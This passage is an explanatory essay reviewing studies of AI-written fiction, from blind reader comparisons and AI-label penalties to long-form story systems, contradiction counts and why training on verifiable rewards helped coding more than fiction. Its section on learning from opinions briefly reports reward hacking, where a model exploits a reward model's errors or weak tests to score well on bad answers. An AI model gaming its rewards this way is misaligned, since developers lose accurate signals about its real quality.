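In a 2023 experiment, published in 2024 as *Art or Artifice?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had creative-writing experts judge 48 stories on 14 criteria. Stories by professional writers passed three to ten times as many criteria as stories by language models.

Students were easier for AI to match. In September 2023, Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 100 prompts as 100 German undergraduates (*I, ChatGPT*, 2025). Each prompt asked for an entertaining story of at most 400 words about a particular character, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes, and an experimenter made sure they didn't use AI on their phones.

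Another 380 people each read one of the 200 stories. The researchers found no difference in how new or entertaining the two kinds of story seemed, but people who read an AI story felt less absorbed in its world. The researchers linked this to ChatGPT's less frequent use of personal pronouns like "she" and "I", which help a reader follow events from a character's point of view.

Porter and Machery (2024) asked non-expert readers to tell AI poems from poems by well-known poets. According to Asano and Bastos's *How Creative is AI writing?* (2026), the readers did worse than chance and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Scoring below chance means they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion, partly because they assumed the poems they liked were written by humans.

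Short forms are hard to judge even without AI. Asano and Bastos mention a 1946 study in which people often couldn't tell haiku by celebrated poets from haiku by amateurs. So when readers can't tell an AI poem from a famous poet's, the AI poem may be very good, or the poems may be too short to judge well.

### A student contest and 25 Japanese stories

In spring 2024 the University of California, Santa Barbara held a student short-story competition that allowed AI. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes how she and two other literature scholars judged the 41 entries without knowing how the students had made them. Sixteen were written entirely by humans, four entirely by AI and 21 by a mixture of the two. All four AI stories finished in the middle of the ranking, and one of the mixed stories won.

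The judges were poor at spotting AI. All three were certain that a rather odd story about sea creatures that end up in a stir-fry relied heavily on AI, but a student had written it alone in 15 to 30 hours. AI wrote the more natural-sounding "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", which took less than an hour to produce.

Most of the entrants had been writing fiction for under a year, so a middle ranking meant doing about as well as a beginner. Park also suspects that AI does well because judges reward tidy organisation, description and realistic dialogue, all of which AI produces easily.

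The winner, Rachel Chang, asked Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built a plot from the answers. She then wrote a draft in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Claude translate it, and revised the result. Many of the entries people wrote with AI took longer to write than the ones people wrote alone.

Asano and Bastos compared these ways of working more systematically in the summer of 2024. They started with the first halves of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers, each a few hundred syllables long. Each story had four endings: the author's own, one ChatGPT-4 wrote without guidance, one it wrote from detailed instructions, and one it wrote with a human writer. Fifty-eight people with a background in writing or literature ranked the endings without knowing which was which.

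An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. Over 25 stories, random rankings would give each version an average of 137.5 points. The joint endings averaged 145.0, the authors' own endings 139.6, the endings from detailed instructions 134.6 and the unguided endings 130.7.

These totals differ only slightly when converted to average ranks, which were 2.40, 2.47, 2.54 and 2.59 out of four. Only the gap between the joint endings and the unguided ones was clearly larger than chance would produce.

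The writers' own endings received some of the highest scores in the study and also some very low ones, while the joint endings rarely scored very high or very low. In group discussions afterwards, readers called the joint endings polished but not very original.

### Trained writers against three models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025, latest version November 2026), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gave models a harder task and asked both kinds of reader to judge the results. They compared work by 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop, with output from three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

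The writers and the models imitated 50 award-winning authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. They wrote three excerpts for each author, and the researchers paired each of these 150 excerpts with one by a model.

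The 28 writers also judged the excerpts, alongside 516 college-educated readers recruited online. No writer judged their own work, and judges saw each pair without knowing who had written what. Some chose the better-written excerpt, while others also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. All of them had to give reasons in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or had AI write their reasons.

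The results are odds ratios. A number above 1 means judges favoured the AI excerpts, and one below 1 means they favoured the human ones. The lower half of the table covers the models with extra training.

| AI excerpts | Judges | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Instructions only | General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 |
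| Trained on the author's books | Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| Trained on the author's books | General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

When the AI was given only instructions, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts (an odds ratio of 0.13 for AI, or about 7.7 for the human excerpts). General readers had no real preference on style but thought the AI excerpts were better written.

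### Training a model on one author's books

In the second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the work of 30 living authors from the list. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut the text into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn a description into a passage in that author's voice. The training data did not include the original passages that the writers had imitated.

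Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which judges compared with the three human attempts at the same task. This time even the trained writers favoured AI, by a wide margin on style and a smaller one on quality. For the typical author, fine-tuning raised the share of judgements that favoured AI by 34.2 percentage points on style and 13.4 on quality. The models' excerpts shared little wording with the original books, so the models weren't simply repeating them.

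Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. Detection software flagged 97% of the AI excerpts written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, partly because the fine-tuned models used fewer clichés.

Training the model and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81 per author. The researchers calculate that trained writers would charge $25,000 for the same number of words. But the $81 doesn't include the work of planning a book, steering the model from scene to scene and editing the text.

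The comparison was somewhat uneven, because a fine-tuned model had learned from everything the author had published, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. Those writers were also graduate students imitating the author's style. Nobody compared the model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro with Ishiguro's own prose to see which was better written, so the study can't show that the models write as well as the authors they imitate.

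Some authors were harder to copy. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon gave the example of Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction relies on transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone. Dhillon thinks one reason is that Tulathimutte has written fewer books, which left less text for training. But across the 30 authors, the improvement from fine-tuning did not correlate with the amount of training text, so Tulathimutte's style may be the better explanation.

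### Why trained writers and other readers disagree

Dhillon attributes the disagreement to the two groups looking for different things. The trained writers disliked stock metaphors, over-explained emotions and superficially smooth prose. General readers cared more about clarity and flow. Stock metaphors may also seem fresh to someone who reads two novels a year, because they have seen them far less often than someone who reads student fiction every week.

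The groups may also have differed in how carefully they read. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need three or four minutes to read two 450-word excerpts. A general reader could skim both, write a plausible reason for their choice and stay in the study, and readers who skim are probably more likely to favor fluent prose.

Asking readers to choose between two texts also favours the one that nobody dislikes. Suppose ten people read a human story and an AI story. Four give the human story 9 out of 10 and six give it 4, while all ten give the AI story 6. Both stories average 6, but six of the ten readers prefer the AI story. This may partly explain the general readers' choices, since the human endings divided opinion much more in the Japanese study.

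A less flattering explanation for the trained writers' judgments is that they may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked excerpts down for that alone, even though the researchers hid who wrote them. The excerpts that looked most like AI to the detection software did worst, and the penalty disappeared after fine-tuning. Both results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if the writers just disliked the clichés.

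General readers slightly preferred AI prose in a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026. More than 86,000 of its readers took the quiz, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% preferred the AI passages.

### What happens when readers see an AI label

In ordinary life, people often know, or think they know, who wrote a story. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found that telling people AI had been used made no meaningful difference to how they rated short stories. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a later paper by the same team covering 16 experiments with 27,491 people, found that disclosure consistently lowered ratings.

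In the experiments in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some of them that a human had written the text. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when people believed AI was involved. An effect that small is easy to miss in a single experiment.

The researchers tried to remove the penalty by changing the point of view, describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration. They also replaced the human characters with aliens, animals and robots, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Readers seemed to find work labelled as AI less authentic and so enjoyed it less. A study covered in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) found that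 people also gave low ratings to human-written stories labelled as AI.

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested the effects of both the writing and what readers were told about its author. In the version published in a journal in 2026, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told each reader that the author was a human or an AI, sometimes falsely.

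Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person wrote a story raised its ratings by about 3%, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). If the two effects are additive, readers would still have rated a correctly labelled AI story slightly higher than a correctly labelled human one. The larger penalty found in the 16 experiments would have erased the AI stories' lead on quality.

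This study is less general than its number of readers suggests. It precisely measured opinions of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Three stories are a tiny sample of what either can write, so the human stories might have won if the study had used three different ones.

In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to say which was which. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gives only the lower figure, which understates how well readers did overall. People did better if they knew AI tools well, but not if they knew fiction well.

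In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it. Those who knew that AI had written it rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to find out how it ended.

Language models are also biased toward text labeled as human-written, more strongly than people are. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), the label raised people's preference for a text by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges' preference by 34.3. When a model grades fiction, it is therefore better not to tell it whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

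### Why these studies don't form a trend

The studies compared models with different kinds of human writers, so arranging the results by date doesn't show that models went from hopeless in 2023 to better than trained writers a year or two later. The models of 2023 did far worse than professionals, but in the same year GPT-3.5 was about as entertaining as students who had 50 minutes to write. If researchers had tested the same models against professionals first and students a year later, the models would have seemed to improve enormously even though they hadn't changed.

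The set-up can matter as much as the model. Fine-tuning raised trained writers' verdict on quality from 0.13 to 1.87 without a newer model. Judges were also given different tasks. Some checked stories against criteria, some picked one of two excerpts, and others ranked four endings. Publication dates are a poor guide to the state of the art, because a paper revised in November 2026 can still be about GPT-4o.

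No published study of short fiction seems to have given each new model the same test, with the same human stories for comparison, which would be a fair way to measure progress. The closest thing is two contests that the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran on his blog two years apart.

In the first test, Lawrence (2023) asked readers to judge pieces of about 350 words about meeting a dragon, written by four published authors and ChatGPT 4. ChatGPT 4 wrote two of the three highest-rated pieces (Lawrence, 2025, *So ... is AI writing any good?*), but the published authors did better overall.

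The second contest, in August 2025, had eight stories about a demon. Four were by well-known fantasy writers, including Robin Hobb and Lawrence, who had sold around 15 million books between them. ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025), Lawrence reports that voters identified the author correctly for three stories and incorrectly for three, and were too evenly split on the other two. The AI stories were rated higher on average, and one of them came first.

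The change is consistent with ChatGPT having become a better writer in those two years, and the human writers were, if anything, more distinguished the second time. But the writers, the topic and the voters had all changed, and Lawrence warns that the test wasn't rigorous. The writers were used to long series, not 350-word stories. Lawrence chose that length because he expected AI to begin to struggle there, which would make the contest close. About 3,000 people voted on whether the first story was human, but only 1,129 rated the last one, so the scores don't all come from the same readers. Each contest also had so few AI stories that a single unusually good one could account for much of the change.

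## Can a model write a book-length story?

A 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long as the excerpts in the largest study of AI fiction. To write a good one, a model has to produce that many words, keep the facts and plot consistent, and hold a reader's interest to the end. Models have clearly improved at writing at length. In 2022 researchers struggled to get them to write 2,000 words, while *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used an inexpensive model to write 100,000-word stories for about $1.32 each. Newer models also seem to contradict themselves less, though the evidence comes from using other models to check for contradictions. Hardly any studies have measured whether people want to finish an AI novel.

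### Writing a story in pieces

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. The system limited GPT-3 to about 750 words of text at a time, so the model could never process the whole story at once.

The system starts with a premise of a sentence or two, and GPT-3 adds a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. GPT-3 then drafts the story in 12 passages, four for each point. Before each passage, the system builds a prompt from the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the full text of the previous passage. GPT-3 writes several versions, and two smaller models pick the one that best fits the outline and follows from what came before. The system also keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and job, and corrects any passage that contradicts the list.

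Human judges compared Re3's planned stories with stories that GPT-3 wrote by continuing from the most recent text. They found a coherent plot in 60.0% of the Re3 stories and 45.7% of the others, and thought 64.0% of the Re3 stories stuck to the premise, against 44.0% of the others. They also found more of the Re3 stories interesting (54.3% against 45.0%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

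Three points give little guidance for a longer story. In *DOC*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) split each point into smaller events and split those again, which produced stories of about 3,500 words. They also added a small model that estimates, token by token, whether the text still matches the current event, and makes words that fit the event more likely. They trained it on passages spliced together to start on topic and then leave it. They dropped the step that corrected facts about characters because it was slow and had made little difference to quality.

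Judges found DOC's plots coherent more often than Re3's, by 22.5 percentage points, and this time the gain in interest was almost as large, at 20.7 points. But they compared passages of only 1,000 to 1,500 words, so they could have liked every passage and still found the whole story unsatisfying.

### The 2,000-word limit

By 2024 leading models could read 100,000 tokens at once, but they still wrote only short texts. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. All of them stopped at around 2,000 words.

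The researchers traced this limit to the example answers that teach a model to follow instructions. In one collection of 180,000 examples, only about one in a thousand was longer than 2,000 words. A model could have read whole novels earlier in its training and still have almost never seen a long reply to a request. To check this, they trained copies of the same model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The copies could then write up to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

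Training on more long examples would fix the problem, but existing models couldn't write them in a single reply. Bai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o work in pieces, much as Re3 did. It planned an answer paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, then wrote the paragraphs in order while rereading everything it had written so far. This increased GPT-4o's output from 2,000 words to about 20,000. They mixed 6,000 long answers made this way with the 180,000 ordinary ones, and smaller models trained on the mixture could write more than 10,000 words in a single reply.

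On requests for 4,000 words or more, writing in pieces raised GPT-4o's score for matching the requested length from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100, and its quality score rose slightly. However, GPT-4o graded the quality of its own work, and only about a quarter of the test requests were for literature or creative writing. The researchers also noticed that the long texts sometimes contained repetition or frequent summaries.

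Models are still unreliable at writing long texts in one go. In a 2026 test by Wan and Chen, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of a 10,000-word target on its first attempt 74% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 21% of the time. Researchers still have models write novel-length texts chapter by chapter.

### Counting contradictions

A longer story gives a model more chances to contradict itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to look for contradictions. In one story, a lady in Victorian London sends a text message from her iPhone. In another, a hospital patient is Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. A mystery writer could include a mismatch like the second one on purpose, which is part of why contradictions are hard to count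 automatically.

The table shows six of the models. The last column is the average of each story's error rate, so it doesn't exactly equal the errors divided by the words.

| Model | Average words written | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Grok-4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
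| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. LongWriter-Zero's developers trained it to write at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. Its stories were longer than the target length, and its error rate was about the same as Grok-4's.

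The number of errors generally rose in proportion to a story's length. Most errors involved facts or the timeline, and they tended to appear around the middle. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models had a lower error rate at 12,000 words than at 3,000, but cautions that this result came from a small set of stories and doesn't mean that longer ones are easier to write.

GPT-5's rate would mean about one contradiction in a whole novel, which is hard to believe. Wan and Chen used the same scoring rule with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found 5.4 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, a later model. Luna is unlikely to be nearly 50 times worse than GPT-5, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore more useful than the counts themselves.

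### From 10,000 words to 100,000

A model judge also overlooks more in a longer text. In an early test by Wan and Chen, the measured error rate fell by roughly 40% when stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000, because the judge couldn't list every contradiction in so much text. They then had it report only contradictions that surfaced in the last 10,000 words or so, checking those words against everything before them. With this method, the judge caught obvious planted contradictions as reliably in long stories as in short ones.

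Wan and Chen's writing system keeps a structured record that it updates after each chapter. The record lists each character's current situation, past events that may matter later, and unresolved plot threads, such as an unexplained clue. To write the next chapter, the model gets the outline and the record, and it can search or reread earlier chapters. Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler system that rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Each new summary can drop a detail that turns out to matter, as with coding agents.

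The table gives the contradictions per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Story length in words | With a running summary | With a structured record |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems performed about equally well at 10,000 words, and the one with the record did better at every longer length tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made more mistakes without the record, even though it searched and reread earlier chapters far more often.

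So stories no longer have to become less coherent as they get longer. But if a 100,000-word story contradicts itself throughout as often as it does in its ending, 7.2 times per 10,000 words, it contains about 70 contradictions. Human novelists make continuity mistakes too, so it is hard to know how bad that is without the same judge's count for published novels. Surge AI found that top models could also lose track of details within a single scene, as when a character sat down in a diner booth and later fell out of a chair.

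### Would anyone finish it?

Wan and Chen also had their model judge rate the quality of the writing, and both chapter-by-chapter systems scored about 9 out of 10 at every length, which is close to saturation. EQ-Bench, a group of public leaderboards that includes a long-form writing test, also uses model judges. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, grades its test of emotional intelligence. Model judges are cheap, but they tend to reward length and style over substance. They also score the whole story however dull it is, so their ratings don't show where a person would have stopped reading. Surge AI uses professional writers as judges for its own writing leaderboard, which is slower and much more expensive.

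Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to have people read whole novels without telling them which ones AI wrote. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their short excerpts are relevant to longer work because a novelist has to sustain the same voice and quality throughout, and people can assemble a book from such excerpts. But the researchers supplied the plots, so the study couldn't show whether a model can invent one that would hold a reader's interest for a whole novel.

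Some of the best evidence comes from books that people chose without knowing how they were made. In 2025 a Japanese web novel called *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a fantasy contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an online list, reports that the author said AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis then cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation and changed its rules. Readers' votes show better than a model's score that the story held their interest, though it isn't clear how much of the plot the author came up with.

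A more famous case is harder to interpret. In September 2026 the Goncourt academy, which awards France's best-known literary prize, put Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* on its first list of 16 books. It removed the novel on 25 September after accusations that Orélien had used AI (Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). The academy said the book was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI (Yaktu, 2026, *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection*). Orélien has denied that a machine generated any sentence in the book.

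The accusations drew on an analysis by Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Its maker had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the program's statistical method leaves some uncertainty. In October Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, dropped him after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the data attached to his working files. Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI he had used. The book impressed a jury of novelists, so it would be the strongest evidence yet that AI can write a good novel if a model wrote most of it, but hardly evidence at all if the model only tidied some sentences.

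Other prize-winning fiction described as "written with AI" sometimes contains little AI text. Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, has about one page of ChatGPT's output among its 143 pages, in the replies of an AI character. In 2026 the organisers of Japan's Hoshi award for short stories counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. The overall winner had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease.

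### What writers and publishers report

The romance novelist Coral Hart has used AI to write 370 novels under 21 pen names since 2025, earning "high six figures", according to a *Guardian* feature quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Hart publishes through Kindle Unlimited, which pays authors per page read, so at least some readers must be getting well past the first chapter. But if "high six figures" means about 800,000, the average book earned only around 2,200, and a few popular titles could account for most of the money. Hart, who describes AI as taking out the friction and the time but not the human, also still has a hand in the books.

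Some writers want AI to edit their work more than to write it for them. Stan argues in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot* that AI can give aspiring novelists the editorial feedback they have long struggled to get. But The A.V. Club's *Read This*, a summary of a *Wired* feature, reports that bestselling authors complain of invented quotations and other problems with the AI tools their publishers use.

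Publishers have mostly been concerned with keeping AI out, and suspicion can be enough to stop a book from being published. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes an author whose agent dropped her in November after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She provided 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans as evidence that she had written it herself, but the suspicion remained. Friedman argues that drafts don't prove a writer worked without AI, because writers can use it throughout revision.

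Authors have reason to hide their use of AI, which makes good evidence about AI novels harder to get. Hart advises other authors not to disclose it, because those who do get insults and death threats. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that around a fifth of recent self-published books contain at least 25% AI-generated text. Many people may therefore have read a partly AI-written book without knowing it.

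Three French technology entrepreneurs want authors to be open about using AI. In October they announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction in French written by a person with AI. The prize had no jury or announced prize money at launch, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). Dancey-Downs argues in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that such a prize sends exactly the wrong message.

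## Why has coding improved faster than creative writing?

The main explanation for why models have improved more at code than at fiction is that code is easier to check. A computer can test whether a program works, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of coding attempts without anyone reading them. A story's quality has to be judged, and judges disagree about it. There is good evidence for this explanation, but money, data and readers' changing tastes probably matter too.

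### Is the gap real?

METR's time horizons grew 91-fold between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but fiction has no comparable measure. A time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, so it can keep doubling, while the share of readers who prefer one text to another can't go above 100%. If readers chose a new model's stories over an old model's nine times out of ten, that wouldn't mean the new stories were nine times as good. The share also depends on which texts a model's stories are compared with, and these have varied from study to study.

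Length is the closest thing to a common measure of progress in coding and creative writing. AI stories grew from about 2,000 words in 2022 to 100,000 in 2026, a 50-fold increase. But METR gives a model credit for a long coding task only if it succeeds, and nobody has shown that readers would finish a 100,000-word AI novel.

Much of the remaining evidence is the impressions of people who use models for both coding and creative writing. Nathan Lambert, who helps train the Olmo family of open language models, points out in his Interconnects newsletter essay *I wrote an AI textbook* that some of the models best known for their writing, such as GPT-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, are already quite old. Since then, he writes, models have gone from okay to superhuman at coding and maths. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also cites research in which combined creativity scores have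 stopped improving. Mark Lawrence's two story contests are weak evidence to the contrary. Coding has therefore improved a lot, by an amount that is fairly well measured, while fiction has probably improved less, though how much is unknown.

### Learning from tests

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on verifiable tasks, which a computer can check. The model tries a task, gets a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned the reward.

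This takes a lot of tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba made them from GitHub pull requests, much as researchers had made SWE-bench. For each pull request, an AI agent writes a script that must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. A built-in check rejects scripts that only search the files for the expected words, because those could pass without running the program. The team started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks, about 350 times as many as SWE-bench.

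*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains what happens next. The model makes 16 attempts at the same problem. In the simplest version, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The program adjusts the model to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, then moves on to other problems.

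If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Difficult tasks with an all-or-nothing reward can therefore be hard to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of several training projects, describes one project that failed with about 280 SWE-bench tasks.

The method can work very well. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a difficult maths contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to recheck its own reasoning. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it was limited at writing, which DeepSeek attributed to training that focused narrowly on reasoning.

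Tests don't capture everything about good programming, either. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass/fail reward treats careful and careless debugging alike if both end in the same result. They had a model compare its own attempts and gave a small bonus to the better debugging, which improved the model's scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### Learning from opinions

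For creative writing, developers usually replace the tests used for coding with a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using test cases for programming problems and a reward model for questions with no definite answer, including creative writing.

Reward models typically learn from pairwise preferences. To train one for R1, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had one of its earlier models choose the better answer in each pair. But a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes and earn high scores for bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found that this could happen if it used the preference reward for too long, so it used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training. Models can exploit weak tests too, but DeepSeek considered tests reliable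 enough to use throughout.

Human judges don't provide a clear signal either. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared writing by AI and trained writers. When the AI had only instructions, the trained writers agreed moderately about which excerpt was better written, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 means people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree). For general readers, kappa was 0.08, so a reward model trained on their choices would have had few consistent preferences to learn.

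Averaging the opinions creates another problem. Developers often train a model to earn high rewards but penalise it for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two story openings, and readers give them average rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. If β is 0.05, the model will choose the first opening 88% of the time after ideal training. If β is 0.02, it will do so more than 99% of the time. Nearly every reader then gets the same opening, even though people prefer it only slightly. This hardly matters for code, because a programmer usually needs only one program that works.

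Raters also seem to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters favoured text that was more likely under a base model (a model before its training to follow instructions), even when the alternatives were equally correct. Even a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would therefore push a model towards conventional writing.

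In *Why AI writing is mid*, another Interconnects essay, Lambert adds that developers often pay raters per answer, which discourages raters from spending time on complex answers. Style also competes with other goals, such as clarity and neutrality, and is harder to measure.

### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for a story 5,000 times each, using five wordings such as "Tell me a story". Half of the 20,000 stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was 900 times as common as in a collection of contemporary novels. The requests gave the models almost no detail to work with, but the researchers saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

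In 2022 Google's writing tool kept adding a character named Sarah because of its hidden examples. The name Elias is harder to explain. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models, because its developer publishes that data. Only about 4% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the stage where the model learns to imitate example answers, 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. A small set of examples seems to have had a very large effect. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from the many other stories that contain adult material or copyrighted characters, but didn't test this.

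In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models for repetitive answers to open-ended requests. They gave each model 100 requests, 50 times each, and compared the answers by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

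Two answers can pass that 0.8 threshold just because they respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas passed it. The pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers, which might also be fairly alike. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

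Training a model to imitate example answers also reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of Olmo 3's answers after each training stage, across 15 kinds of task. One version lost 62% of its variety while learning to imitate answers from two other models, and another 4% in preference training. A second version, which learned from a wider mix of answers, lost 38% during imitation and another 23% in preference training.

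Their results for stories show most clearly that the training that made the writing better also made it less varied. A measure of how many really different stories the model wrote in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for these two versions, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped the imitation and preference stages, and were trained only by reinforcement learning on rewards unrelated to fiction, kept nearly all the variety but were preferred only about half the time.

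### When people borrow the ideas

AI can also make people's own writing more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some had no AI help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

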